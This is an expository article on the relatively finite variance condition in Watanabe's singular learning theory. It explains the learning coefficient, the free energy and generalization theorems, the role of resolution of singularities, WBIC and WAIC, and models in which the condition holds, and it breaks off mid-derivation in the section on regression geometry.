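# The relatively finite variance condition in Watanabe's singular learning theory

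## What Watanabe's theorems say and what the condition requires

Relatively finite variance is a technical condition in singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe has developed since about 1999. The theory describes Bayesian inference in models such as neural networks and mixture distributions, where many parameter settings can give the same predictions and the classical large-sample formulas break down. Its main theorems describe how well such a model accounts for its data and predicts new data as the sample grows. If the process that generates the data lies outside the model, as it usually does with real data, the theorems also require relatively finite variance, which means that the variance of a certain log-likelihood ratio is at most a constant times its mean.

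### Bayesian learning

An unknown *true distribution* q(x) generates n independent samples X_1, …, X_n. The statistician chooses a *model*, which is a family of distributions p(x|w) with one member for each parameter w in a set W of d-dimensional vectors, and a *prior* φ(w), a probability density on W. For a neural network, w is the list of weights and x is an input together with its label. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior*, which gives more weight to parameters that made the data more probable:

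p(w | X_1, …, X_n) = φ(w) ∏ p(X_i|w) / Z_n, where Z_n = ∫ φ(w) ∏ p(X_i|w) dw.

To predict a new observation, a Bayesian does not settle on one w. The *predictive distribution* p*(x) averages p(x|w) over the whole posterior.

The normalizing constant Z_n, the *marginal likelihood*, is the probability (or density) that the model and prior together gave to the data in advance. Its negative logarithm is the *free energy*,

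F_n = −log Z_n,

and a statistician who compares two models on the same data prefers the one with the lower free energy. The *generalization loss* measures prediction instead. It is the expected log loss of the predictive distribution on a fresh sample X from q:

G_n = −E[log p*(X)].

The predictive probability of the next sample is Z_{n+1}/Z_n, so the average of G_n equals the average increase in free energy when one more sample arrives (Watanabe, 2024, *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*).

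Both depend on the *log loss* of individual parameters and on its sample average:

L(w) = −E[log p(X|w)], L_n(w) = −(1/n) ∑ log p(X_i|w).

L(w) is the entropy of the true distribution q plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(q‖p_w), a nonnegative measure of how far the model's distribution at w is from q. A parameter that minimizes L therefore gives the distribution in the model closest to q. W0 is the set of these *optimal parameters*, and w0 is any one of them. The *excess loss* K(w) = L(w) − L(w0) is zero on W0 and positive everywhere else.

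### Realizable, regular and singular

A true distribution q(x) is *realizable* when the model contains it, so that q(x) = p(x|w0) for some parameter w0. For example, suppose the model is N(θ, 1), a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance fixed at 1. If the data come from N(0, 1), the truth is realizable, with θ = 0. If they come from N(0, 4), the truth is not realizable because changing the mean doesn't change the variance, though the best fit is still θ = 0.

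A truth is *regular* for a model when there is a single optimal parameter w0 and the Hessian of L (its matrix of second derivatives) is positive definite at w0. The excess loss near w0 is then approximately quadratic and increases in every direction. Both normal examples are regular because K(θ) = θ²/2 in each, so an unrealizable truth can still be regular.

Every other case is *singular*. Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, give a standard small example in which the data come from N(0, 1) and the model is a mixture of two normals, αN(μ1, 1) + (1 − α)N(μ2, 1). The mixture matches the true distribution for any α when μ1 = μ2 = 0, and for any μ2 when α = 1 and μ1 = 0. The optimal parameters therefore form intersecting lines, and K is constant along each. Similarly, if a hidden unit in a neural network has outgoing weight zero, its incoming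 weights can take any value without changing the output.

Some authors call a model regular or singular on its own, according to whether different parameters always give different distributions. In his papers from 2010 onward, Watanabe applies the terms to a true distribution and a model together, and the variance condition also depends on both.

### The learning coefficient

In a regular problem the number of parameters d determines how fast the posterior can concentrate. In a singular problem the right number is usually smaller, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, explain it by measuring how many parameters are nearly optimal. Let V(ε) be the volume, weighted by the prior, of the parameters whose excess loss is below ε. As ε shrinks to zero,

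V(ε) ≈ C · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

for some constant C > 0. The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*, and the positive integer m is its *multiplicity*. Algebraic geometers know λ as the real log canonical threshold. It is always a positive rational number.

Two examples with two parameters show what λ measures. If K = w1² + w2², the parameters with K below ε fill a disc of area πε, so λ = 1, which is d/2. If K = w1²w2⁴, they fill a region that lies along the two axes, and its area shrinks only like ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. When ε drops from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸, the disc shrinks to one ten-thousandth of its area and the second region to about a tenth. A small λ means that good parameters are plentiful. Lau and colleagues describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter region when an already small tolerance is halved.

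The multiplicity adds a logarithmic correction. For example, if K = a²b² on the square −1 ≤ a, b ≤ 1, then the area where K is below ε is 2√ε · (2 + log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Either factor alone would give the exponent 1/2, and the logarithm appears because both do so at once. Watanabe's general method changes coordinates until K is a product of even powers. Each coordinate then contributes an exponent, λ is the smallest of them, and m is the largest number of coordinates that attain it together.

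We can equivalently define λ and m using the zeta function ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw, which is convenient for calculation. Its largest pole is −λ, and m is the order of that pole. For the model N(θ, 1) with truth N(0, 1) and a uniform prior on [−1, 1], the integral is 1/(2^z(2z + 1)). The pole is at −1/2, so λ = 1/2.

For every regular problem whose prior is positive at w0, λ = d/2 and m = 1. For the normal mixture above, which has three parameters, Takio and Suzuki quote λ = 3/4, half the regular value. The learning coefficient λ depends on the true distribution as well as the model, so a network's architecture alone does not determine it.

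### The two theorems

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, states the free energy formula as follows:

F_n = nL_n(w0) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + R_n,

where R_n is a random term that converges in distribution as n grows, and so stays bounded in probability. The first term is the fit of the best parameter to the data. The second is a penalty for complexity, with λ in the place where the older Bayesian information criterion (BIC) has d/2.

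In one of Watanabe's worked examples, the penalty λ log n is half the BIC penalty. The example comes from a small neural network with a realizable truth and has excess loss K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴ in three parameters, with λ = 3/4 and m = 1. At n = 10,000, λ log n is about 6.9 and the BIC penalty is about 13.8.

The second theorem concerns prediction. Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku (2025), in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models*, set it beside the first:

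E[G_n] = L(w0) + λ/n + terms smaller than 1/n.

After learning from n samples, the average loss exceeds that of the best parameter by λ/n to leading order. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2020) gives the next term as −(m − 1)/(n log n). The free energy suggests this formula, since log(n + 1) − log n is close to 1/n, but does not prove it, because the bounded remainder could in principle change by more than 1/n from one sample to the next.

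A rough calculation shows how the volume of good parameters gets into the free energy. Write K_n(w) = L_n(w) − L_n(w0) for the excess loss on the sample. Then

Z_n = exp(−nL_n(w0)) · ∫ exp(−nK_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

K_n is K plus sampling noise. Without the noise, the integrand would be negligible except where K is at most about 1/n, and the integral would be roughly V(1/n), which behaves like n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Its negative logarithm would be λ log n − (m − 1) log log n. With the noise, this calculation still holds only if the noise near W0 is small enough compared with K.

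The same question matters in statistical practice. Watanabe's model-selection scores, WAIC and WBIC, estimate the generalization loss and the free energy, respectively, from the data alone, without knowledge of λ. Hayashi and colleagues, who do not assume a realizable truth, note that their four conditions, including relatively finite variance, are equivalent to those underlying both scores.

### The condition

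The noise in question comes from the *log density ratio*

f(x, w) = log p(x|w0) − log p(x|w),

which records how much better the optimal parameter does than w on the single observation x. Its mean under q is K(w), and its average over the sample is K_n(w). The model has *relatively finite variance* if there is a constant c > 0 such that

E[f] ≥ c · E[f²]

for all w, or for all w near W0.

On the right-hand side, E[f²] equals Var(f) + K², where K is the mean of f. Near W0 the excess loss K is small and K² is smaller still, so the inequality amounts to a bound on the variance, Var(f) ≤ C · K(w) for some constant C. The theory's other assumptions already ensure that the variance is finite. Both the variance and the mean go to zero as the distribution at w approaches the optimal one, and the condition requires the variance to stay finite relative to the mean, which is where its name comes from.

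In the normal model, suppose the data have mean 0 and variance σ². Then f = θ²/2 − θx, which has mean θ²/2 and variance σ²θ². The ratio of variance to mean is 2σ² at every θ other than 0, which gives 2 for the realizable truth N(0, 1) and 8 for the unrealizable truth N(0, 4). Both satisfy the condition, and here the misfit only makes the constant larger. The condition would fail if the mean shrank like θ⁴ while the variance still shrank like θ², because the ratio would then grow without limit as θ approached 0.

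A sum of n independent copies of f has mean nK and standard deviation √(n · Var(f)). Under the condition, the standard deviation is at most a constant multiple of √(nK). At parameters where nK is about 1, the noise is therefore also of order 1, so it can change the bounded term R_n but not the logarithm that precedes it.

### Wordings from 2010 to 2026

The condition appears in two of Watanabe's papers from 2010, in different forms. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, assumed that all optimal parameters share one distribution p0 and called the pair of truth and model *renormalizable*, a word from physics, if there are constants A > 0 and ε > 0 such that

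L(w) − L(w0) ≥ A · D(p0‖p_w) whenever D(p0‖p_w) ≤ ε.

The right-hand side measures how far the model's distribution is from the best fit, and the left-hand side measures how much the expected loss increases as a result when the data come from q. If a pair is renormalizable, moving in any direction that noticeably changes the distribution also noticeably increases the expected loss.

From this inequality Watanabe derived another: K(w) is at least a constant times the average of f² *under p0*. He then described the condition informally as a bound on the fluctuation by the mean. (The paper gives the variance of f near W0 as half the divergence D(p0‖p_w). For a realizable truth the factor should be 2, as the normal example confirms.)

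The other paper, *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2010), drops the divergence and assumes E[f] ≥ c · E[f²] directly, with both averages under q, for all w with K(w) ≤ ε. The WBIC paper, dated 2012 and published in 2013, repeats essentially the same condition, and later authors often cite it from there. This version is more natural for the proofs, which need to bound the noise of samples drawn from q.

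The p0 version and the q version are identical when the truth is realizable, because then p0 is q. They are also equivalent, with different constants, whenever the ratio q(x)/p0(x) stays between two positive numbers. This is always true when there are finitely many possible outcomes and both distributions give each one positive probability. When q has much heavier tails than the best fit, one version can hold while the other fails. Let the model be N(0, v) with unknown variance v, and let q be Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has variance 3 but an infinite fourth moment. The best fit is v = 3. Near it, both the excess loss and the divergence from p0 grow like (v − 3)², so the pair is renormalizable. But f contains a multiple of x², so E[f²] under q is infinite for every v other than 3. Watanabe excludes such cases by separately requiring f to have enough finite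 moments under q.

Some later statements of the condition, such as Nagayasu and Watanabe's and the one in Watanabe's 2024 review, require the inequality at every w in W instead of only near W0. On a compact W this is no stronger, because away from W0 the excess loss is at least some ε > 0 and E[f²] has a finite maximum M, so the inequality holds there with the constant ε/M. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, require E[f²] ≤ c0 · K(w), which is the same condition with c0 = 1/c. The papers of 2010 and 2012 number the assumption but do not name it. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, call it relatively finite variance and cite Definition 7 of Watanabe's 2018 textbook.

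Lau and colleagues state the condition in two parts. The first is *essential uniqueness*, which means that all optimal parameters give the same distribution, though the parameters may differ. The second is the inequality E[f] ≥ c · E[f²]. The first part is redundant because f has mean zero at any other optimal parameter, and the inequality then forces f itself to be zero. Troiani and Murfet draw the same conclusion and add that the definition therefore does not depend on the choice of w0.

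Watanabe had to assume essential uniqueness separately in the renormalizable form, because the inequality there does not imply it. If two different distributions p0 and p1 fit the truth equally well, a small enough neighbourhood of p0 does not contain p1, and the inequality may hold throughout that neighbourhood. In the later form, the region K(w) ≤ ε contains every optimal parameter, however far apart they lie, so the inequality must hold at all of them. The free energy formula requires uniqueness in any case, because without it the leading term nL_n(w0) would depend on the choice of w0.

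### The other assumptions

The remaining assumptions are milder. The samples are independent draws from q. The parameter set W is compact, and finitely many analytic inequalities define its boundary. The prior is a nonnegative analytic function times a positive smooth one. The log density ratio f must be analytic in w and have a finite s-th moment under q. The required s varies from 8 in Watanabe's 2010 paper on cross-validation to 2 in the statement by Troiani and Murfet. Lau and colleagues stress that these conditions are sufficient and that many results hold without some of them. A modeller can satisfy most of them by choosing the model and prior carefully. Relatively finite variance is harder to ensure because it depends on how the unknown q relates to the model. Watanabe's 2010 paper remarks that a regular or realizable truth satisfies it in ordinary learning problems, but that a truth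 both singular and unrealizable satisfies it only in some cases.

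## Where the proof uses the condition

The rough calculation that gave λ log n ignored the sampling noise in K_n. Watanabe's proof accounts for this noise, and it uses relatively finite variance at one step, a division that controls the noise right up to the optimal parameters.

### The noise as a ratio

The sampling error in K_n(w) has variance Var(f)/n. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, measures this error against the square root of K by writing

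nK_n(w) = nK(w) − √(nK(w)) · ξ_n(w), where ξ_n(w) = (1/√n) ∑ (K(w) − f(X_i, w)) / √K(w).

For any fixed w with K(w) > 0, ξ_n(w) is approximately normal for large n by the central limit theorem. Its mean is zero and its variance is Var(f)/K, the ratio that the condition keeps finite.

On W0 the fraction becomes 0/0. For example, in the model N(θ, 1) with truth N(0, 1), f = θ²/2 − θx and K = θ²/2. Let S = (X_1 + … + X_n)/√n, which has distribution N(0, 1). Then ξ_n is √2·S for every positive θ and −√2·S for every negative θ, so no value at θ = 0 makes it continuous. With two unknown means θ1 and θ2, ξ_n is √2(θ1S1 + θ2S2)/√(θ1² + θ2²), where S1 and S2 are independent standard normals, and its limit at the origin depends on the direction of approach.

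In both examples, the variance of ξ_n is 2 wherever ξ_n is defined, so the condition holds. But ξ_n is undefined exactly where the posterior concentrates, so the proof also needs a change of coordinates.

### Resolution of singularities

For the two means, polar coordinates are enough. With θ1 = √2·r cos φ and θ2 = √2·r sin φ, we get K = r² and ξ_n = √2(S1 cos φ + S2 sin φ), which is defined and continuous even at r = 0. The point θ = 0 becomes a circle of points, one for each direction φ.

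A theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 guarantees something similar for every analytic K ≥ 0. It supplies new coordinates u, with w = g(u), in which

K(g(u)) = u^(2k), short for u_1^(2k_1) · u_2^(2k_2) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d).

The exponents k_j are nonnegative integers, and at least one is positive. The prior density times the Jacobian (the volume factor of the change of coordinates) becomes a positive function times |u_1^(h_1) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|. The map g is one-to-one away from W0. Describing g near W0 usually takes several coordinate patches. An algorithm finds them by repeatedly replacing points or curves with the set of directions through them.

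The learning coefficient λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and patches. In the polar example, the volume factor is 2r, so the coordinate r has h = 1 and k = 1, which gives λ = 1.

The function K = a²b² needs no change of coordinates because it is already a product of even powers. Here k = (1, 1) and h = (0, 0), so both coordinates contribute 1/2, which agrees with λ = 1/2 and m = 2 from the area calculation. *Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020) has a two-parameter example that reduces to the same exponents, with the caution that a single map is not always enough. Watanabe's WBIC paper uses four patches for the neural-network example K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. One of them sets c = ab(bv − 1) with a new coordinate v, which turns K into a²b⁴(1 + v²) with volume factor |ab²|. The factor 1 + v² is positive, so it does not affect the exponents. The coordinate a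 contributes (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and b contributes (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4, which is the value of λ.

The proof so far has not used relatively finite variance. λ and m depend only on K and the prior, so they exist even when the true distribution violates the condition. However, the connection between λ and the free energy may then fail.

### Dividing by u^k

The next step takes a factor u^k out of the log density ratio itself. Suppose first that there is one coordinate u, with K = u^(2k). Since f is analytic in u and vanishes at the optimal parameter, it has an expansion

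f = f_1(x)u + f_2(x)u² + f_3(x)u³ + …

The condition says that E[f²] is at most a constant times u^(2k). If k is 2 or more and f_1 is not zero, then E[f²] shrinks only like u², which is too slow. So f_1 must be zero, and the same argument removes every coefficient before f_k. What remains starts at u^k, and therefore

f(x, g(u)) = u^k · a(x, u),

where a(x, u) is analytic in u. This is the *standard form* of the log density ratio. (The function a(x, u) has nothing to do with the parameter a in a²b².) With several coordinates, Watanabe divides by the power of each one in turn. Because E[f] = u^(2k), the mean of a(X, u) is u^k.

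In the one-parameter normal example, θ = √2·u gives K = u² and

f = u² − √2·ux = u(u − √2·x),

so a(x, u) = u − √2·x. A normal distribution with mean √2·ab and variance 1 has K = a²b² under the same truth, and its log density ratio factors the same way, as ab(ab − √2·x).

Without the condition, the division can fail. Suppose K = u⁴ but f contains a term −ux, where x has mean zero and variance one, as in a model that Watanabe constructed in 2010. The term averages to zero, so it does not contribute to K. Dividing f by u² turns the term into −x/u, whose variance 1/u² grows without bound as u approaches 0, so no analytic function a(x, u) satisfies f = u²a(x, u).

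The converse also holds. If f = u^k · a(x, u), then E[f²] = K · E[a²], and E[a²] has a finite maximum on a compact set, so the condition holds. When K is a product of even powers, the condition is therefore equivalent to the standard form, and a weaker assumption would require a different proof. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) also treats the condition as the additional assumption under which the usual theory holds.

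When the truth is realizable, the division always works, and *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 2007) proves that E[a(X, u)²] = 2 wherever K = 0. In the normal example, a(x, 0) = −√2·x, which has second moment 2. If the data come from N(0, 4) instead, the second moment is 8.

*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) develops a finite-sample theory and objects that Watanabe's approach often requires checking technical conditions after the change of coordinates. However, a modeller can check relatively finite variance in the original coordinates, because the condition compares two functions of w and changing coordinates does not affect the comparison.

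### The empirical process

With the standard form in hand, define

ξ_n(u) = (1/√n) ∑ (u^k − a(X_i, u)).

Then

nK_n(g(u)) = n·u^(2k) − √n · u^k · ξ_n(u).

This equation is exact and no longer contains the problematic denominator. At every u, including the points that g maps to W0, ξ_n(u) is a sum of n independent mean-zero terms, divided by √n.

The central limit theorem applies to ξ_n(u) at one u at a time, but the marginal likelihood is an integral over all u, so the proof requires ξ_n to converge as a function of u. Its limit ξ is a *Gaussian process*, a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. The covariance of ξ(u) and ξ(v) is E[a(X, u)a(X, v)] − u^k v^k. The compact parameter set and the assumptions on the moments of f also keep the largest value of |ξ_n(u)| bounded in probability.

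For the two means, the limit varies with the direction φ, and its covariance at φ and φ′ on the circle r = 0 is 2 cos(φ − φ′). In the one-parameter example, the process is √2·S at every u. Dividing by u, which changes sign at zero, instead of by √K = |u| removes the jump there.

### Rescaling

Now put t = n·u^(2k), which is n times the excess loss. Where u^k is positive, the exponent in the marginal likelihood becomes

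−nK_n = −t + √t · ξ_n(u),

and where u^k is negative the second term changes sign. The signal t and the noise √t·ξ_n are both of order one when t is, whatever the sample size. For large t the signal wins, since t outgrows √t and ξ_n is bounded, so the integral over t converges.

The sample size now matters only through the amount of prior volume at each t. The volume formula for λ implies that the prior mass with excess loss between s and s + ds is roughly proportional to s^(λ−1) · (log 1/s)^(m−1) ds. Substituting s = t/n gives, to leading order,

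n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1) · t^(λ−1) dt.

On the square −1 ≤ a, b ≤ 1, the region where a²b² lies between s and s + ds has area exactly s^(−1/2) · log(1/s) ds. Substituting s = t/n gives n^(−1/2) · t^(−1/2) · (log n − log t) dt, whose leading term for large n has the factor log n required for m = 2.

Z_n · exp(nL_n(w0)) is approximately n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1) times an integral of t^(λ−1) exp(−t + √t·ξ_n(u)) over t and over the part of the optimal set that attains λ and m. Its negative logarithm is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a random term, the R_n of the free energy formula. R_n converges in distribution because ξ_n does.

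We can carry out the whole integral for the one-parameter example. With a uniform prior on [−1, 1],

Z_n · exp(nL_n(w0)) ≈ (1/√(2n)) ∫ t^(−1/2) e^(−t) · ½(e^(√(2t)·S) + e^(−√(2t)·S)) dt = √(π/(2n)) · e^(S²/2),

where t runs from zero to infinity and the two exponentials come from positive and negative u. Hence

F_n ≈ nL_n(w0) + ½ log n − S²/2 − ½ log(π/2).

The coefficient of log n is λ = 1/2, and the last constant is about 0.23. The noise appears only in S²/2, which does not grow with n. If f contained the term −ux with K = u⁴, the same substitution would leave noise of size n^(1/4) · t^(1/4) · |S|, which grows with n.

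The proof does not need the condition for most of the parameter set. Without division by √K, the noise in nK_n is at most of order √n over all of W, and nK is much larger than this wherever K ≥ n^(−r) for some r below 1/2. Those parameters therefore contribute negligibly to Z_n. Watanabe's lemma to this effect assumes relatively finite variance, but its proof does not use it. At n = 10,000, this argument shows that parameters with K well above 0.01 are negligible, but the free energy formula depends on those with K around 0.0001. The condition controls the noise between these two scales.

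### WBIC

WBIC, the *widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, estimates the free energy, which takes a lot of computation to calculate directly, from a single average. This is the average of nL_n(w) under a *tempered posterior*, which is proportional to φ(w) ∏ p(X_i|w)^β, with β = 1/log n. A value of β below 1 weakens the influence of the data.

One average can be enough because of the mean value theorem. Let F(β) be minus the logarithm of ∫ φ(w) ∏ p(X_i|w)^β dw. Then F(0) = 0, F(1) = F_n, and the derivative of F at β is the average of nL_n under the tempered posterior, so that average equals F_n exactly at some β* between 0 and 1. This holds for any model in which L_n is not constant, with or without relatively finite variance.

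Watanabe uses the condition to show that β* is close to 1/log n. Rescaling with t = nβ·u^(2k) changes the exponent to −t + √β·√t·ξ_n(u), so the random term shrinks as β goes to zero. The average of nK_n is then about λ/β, which equals λ log n at β = 1/log n. WBIC therefore has the same two leading terms as the free energy, nL_n(w0) + λ log n, with an error of order at most √(log n).

In the normal example, the tempered average of nK_n is very nearly 1/(2β) − S²/2. WBIC is then nL_n(w0) + ½ log n − S²/2, which exceeds F_n by the constant 0.23. At n = 10,000, the exact β* is about 0.114, compared with 0.109 for 1/log n.

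### The singular fluctuation and WAIC

For prediction, the proof needs a second constant besides λ. The *functional variance* measures how much the posterior still disagrees about the individual data points:

V_n = ∑ Var_w[log p(X_i|w)],

where Var_w is the variance over the posterior with the data held fixed. Up to a term that does not depend on w, log p(X_i|w) is −f(X_i, w). The standard form and the rescaling give |f(X_i, w)| = |a(X_i, u)| · √(t/n), so each of the n variances is of order 1/n and their sum is of order one. Under the condition, E[V_n] converges to a finite limit 2ν, and Watanabe calls ν the *singular fluctuation*. Watanabe's 2024 review keeps the two constants apart in this way: it defines λ first, and adds relatively finite variance afterwards to prove that ν is finite.

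The singular fluctuation determines how far the training loss T_n = −(1/n) ∑ log p*(X_i) understates the loss on new data. Watanabe derives

E[T_n] = L(w0) + (λ − 2ν)/n + terms smaller than 1/n,

whereas E[G_n] is L(w0) + λ/n to the same order. The gap is 2ν/n, and V_n/n estimates it from the data. The *widely applicable information criterion*, WAIC, is accordingly T_n + V_n/n, and its average equals that of G_n up to terms smaller than 1/n.

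In a regular problem, ν is half the trace of IJ⁻¹, where I is the covariance matrix of the gradient of log p(X|w) at w0 and J is the Hessian of L there. In the normal model, ν can differ from λ. For data from N(0, 1), both equal 1/2. For data from N(0, 4), λ is still 1/2 but ν is 2. The average training loss is then about 3.5/n below L(w0) and the average generalization loss 0.5/n above it, a gap of about 4/n. The Akaike information criterion adds d/n = 1/n to the training loss, which corrects only a quarter of this gap. WAIC adds V_n/n, which corrects the whole gap because V_n is close to 4 here.

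Under the same assumptions, Hayashi and colleagues found that, on average, WBIC exceeds n times WAIC by λ(log n − 1) minus the singular fluctuation of the tempered posterior, up to terms that vanish as n grows. In the realizable normal example this difference is ½ log n − 1, which agrees with the values above.

Leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each data point from the other n − 1, needs no such theory to be right on average. Its expected value equals the expected generalization loss after n − 1 samples by construction, as Watanabe points out in the paper on cross-validation. The condition is needed for sharper statements about individual samples. Under it, WAIC and the cross-validation loss C_n differ only by an amount of order 1/n², and

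(G_n − L(w0)) + (C_n − L_n(w0)) = 2λ/n + terms smaller than 1/n.

Both brackets on the left are random, but their sum is nearly constant. A sample that gives an unusually low cross-validation error therefore gives an unusually high generalization error.

WAIC can still estimate the generalization loss when the assumptions used in its proof fail. In the 2010 model where f contains a term that K does not, Watanabe found that V_n grows without limit and the λ/n law fails, but the average of WAIC still matches the average generalization loss to leading order. The argument requires only that certain higher-order terms in the expansion of the losses be small enough. Watanabe verified this for that model and left the general case open.

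## Models in which the condition is guaranteed

A modeller who does not know the true distribution cannot compute E[f] and E[f²], but can assume a more familiar condition that implies relatively finite variance. Realizability is enough if the tails of f are not too heavy, and so is regularity. In regression with Gaussian noise, the condition also holds if the functions in the model form a convex set.

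### Realizable truths

If the truth is realizable, then p(x|w) = q(x)·e^(−f(x,w)). Both densities integrate to 1, so E[e^(−f)] = 1, and we can add E[e^(−f)] − 1 to the mean of f without changing it:

K(w) = E[f] = E[f + e^(−f) − 1].

The log density ratio f takes both signs, but t + e^(−t) − 1 is never negative and is close to t²/2 when t is small. Its ratio to t² falls steadily as t increases, from 0.72 at t = −1 to 0.5 at 0, 0.37 at 1 and 0.09 at 10. If f(x, w) ≤ M for all x and w, it follows that

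E[f] ≥ c · E[f²], with c = (M + e^(−M) − 1)/M².

The condition holds even if f takes large negative values, because M bounds f only from above. The bound therefore rules out only parameters that make some outcome far less probable than it really is. For a fair coin and a model that allows any probability of heads from 0.1 to 0.9, f is at most log 5, or about 1.61, which gives c ≈ 0.31.

Watanabe's short proof from 2010 uses the inequality only for |t| below some ε, but in many models f has no upper bound. In the normal model, for example, f = a²/2 − ax is unbounded above in x for every nonzero a. Realizability alone does not guarantee the condition. Let q(x) = 2/x³ for x ≥ 1, which has mean 2 and infinite variance, and let p(x|w) be proportional to q(x)·e^(−wx) for w between 0 and 1. The true distribution is realizable, with w = 0. At every other w, f is wx plus a constant, so E[f] is finite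 and E[f²] is infinite.

The condition holds under an additional assumption on the tails. Let f̄(x) be the largest value of |f(x, w)| over all w. Troiani and Murfet assume that this envelope has a finite s-th moment, with s at least 2. For any M, keep only the observations x with f̄(x) ≤ M. Since f + e^(−f) − 1 is never negative, dropping the other observations cannot increase its integral. The kept observations therefore contribute at most a constant times K to E[f²].

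In the coordinates where K = u^(2k), the division argument from the proof of the standard form then shows that every term of f not divisible by u^k vanishes for these observations. Because M was arbitrary, those terms vanish for almost every x. Hence f = u^k · a(x, u), which is equivalent to relatively finite variance.

For the model N(a, 1) with truth N(0, 1), E[f] = a²/2 and E[f²] = a² + a⁴/4, so

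E[f]/E[f²] = 1/(2 + a²/2).

The ratio is close to 1/2 near the truth and drops to 1/4 at a = ±2. If a ranges over [−A, A], the condition holds with c = 1/(2 + A²/2), but no single c works on the whole real line. Van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015) point out in *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning* that this failure is unrelated to how hard the mean is to learn. The sample mean has an expected excess loss of exactly 1/(2n), whatever the range of a. Only very distant means violate the inequality, and they fit so badly that the data easily rule them out. A bound on the variance alone would avoid the problem, since Var(f) = 2K for every a. Watanabe avoids it by requiring a compact parameter set.

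Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, checks the full list of Watanabe's hypotheses for polynomial neural networks, which use powers as activation functions. An observation is the vector of coefficients of the polynomial that the network computes, plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each coordinate, and the truth is realizable. If δ(w) is the difference between the coefficient vector at w and the true one, then

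K = ‖δ(w)‖²/(2σ²) and E[f²] = K(2 + K).

The condition therefore holds with c = 1/(2 + D²/(2σ²)), where D is the largest value of ‖δ(w)‖ on the parameter set. Graziani also bounds |f| by the envelope (D/σ)‖ε‖ + D²/(2σ²), where ε is a standard normal vector. This envelope has finite moments of every order.

The smallest network of this kind computes b·a^r·x^r from two weights a and b between −1 and 1. If the true polynomial is zero, λ = 1/(2r), and if it is nonzero and within the model's range, λ = 1/2. The formula for E[f²] is the same in both cases, so a more singular truth does not make the variance harder to control.

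Realizability is safest to assume in experiments where a network of the same architecture generated the labels.

### Regular truths

For the unrealizable truth N(0, 4), the mean of f is still a²/2 but E[f²] is 4a² + a⁴/4, so

E[f]/E[f²] = 1/(8 + a²/2).

The condition holds with a smaller constant, so it is weaker than realizability. The earlier proof does not cover this case because E[e^(−f)] is now e^(3a²/2), which is greater than 1.

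A different argument works for every regular truth whose best parameter w0 lies in the interior of W. The Hessian of L is positive definite at w0, so near w0 the excess loss is at least κ|w − w0|² for some κ > 0. Meanwhile f is zero at w0, so |f(x, w)| is at most S(x)·|w − w0|, where S(x) is the largest length of the gradient of f near w0. If E[S²] is finite, then

E[f²] ≤ E[S²] · |w − w0|² ≤ (E[S²]/κ) · K(w).

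Away from w0, compactness gives the inequality as before.

As w approaches w0 along a direction v, E[f]/E[f²] tends to vᵀJv/(2vᵀIv), where J is again the Hessian at w0 and I is the covariance matrix of the gradient. If the truth is realizable, I = J and the limit is 1/2 in every direction. When the truth is N(0, 4), J = 1 and I = 4, so the limit is 1/8. In a regular problem, misfit can change the limit but cannot make it zero.

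*Fast learning rates with heavy-tailed losses* (2016) derives a similar condition for non-Bayesian estimators, assuming a unique interior minimum with a positive definite Hessian. It also gives a weaker result for flatter minima. For example, if K grows only like the fourth power of |w − w0|, the argument above bounds E[f²] by a multiple of √K, which is much larger than K near the minimum.

Neural networks are rarely regular, so a criterion for them has to concern the functions instead of the weights.

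### Regression as a question of distance

Suppose a regression model with input x and output y is y ~ N(μ_w(x), 1), where the *mean function* μ_w might be a neural network. Let μ*(x) be the true mean of y given x, and μ_0 the mean function at an optimal parameter. The true noise y − μ*(x) has mean zero and variance τ² > 0 at every x, but it need not be Gaussian. For a function g of the input, let ‖g‖² = E[g(x)²], where the expectation is over the distribution of inputs.

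The log density ratio is half the difference between two squared errors:

f = ½(y − μ_w(x))² − ½(y − μ_0(x))².

Its mean is

K(w) = ½(‖μ* − μ_w‖² − ‖μ* − μ_0‖²),

so the best fit μ_0 is the function in the model nearest to μ*. To find the second moment, factor f as

f = (μ_w − μ_0) · (½(μ_w + μ_0) − y).

Suppose that μ* and all the mean functions in the model stay between −B and B. Then, at any given x, the mean square of ½(μ_w + μ_0) − y lies between τ² and τ² + 4B². Therefore E[f²] lies between τ² and τ² + 4B² times ‖μ_w − μ_0‖². Up to a constant factor, we can replace E[f²] with this squared distance, and relatively finite variance becomes

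‖μ* − μ_w‖² − ‖μ* − μ_0‖² ≥ c · ‖μ_w − μ_0‖²

for some c > 0, which is generally not the same number as in E[f] ≥ c · E[f²]. The parameters now matter only through the functions they produce.

This inequality has a simple geometric meaning. Expanding the squares turns it into

2⟨μ_w − μ_0, μ* − μ_0⟩ ≤ (1 − c) · ‖μ_w − μ_0‖²,

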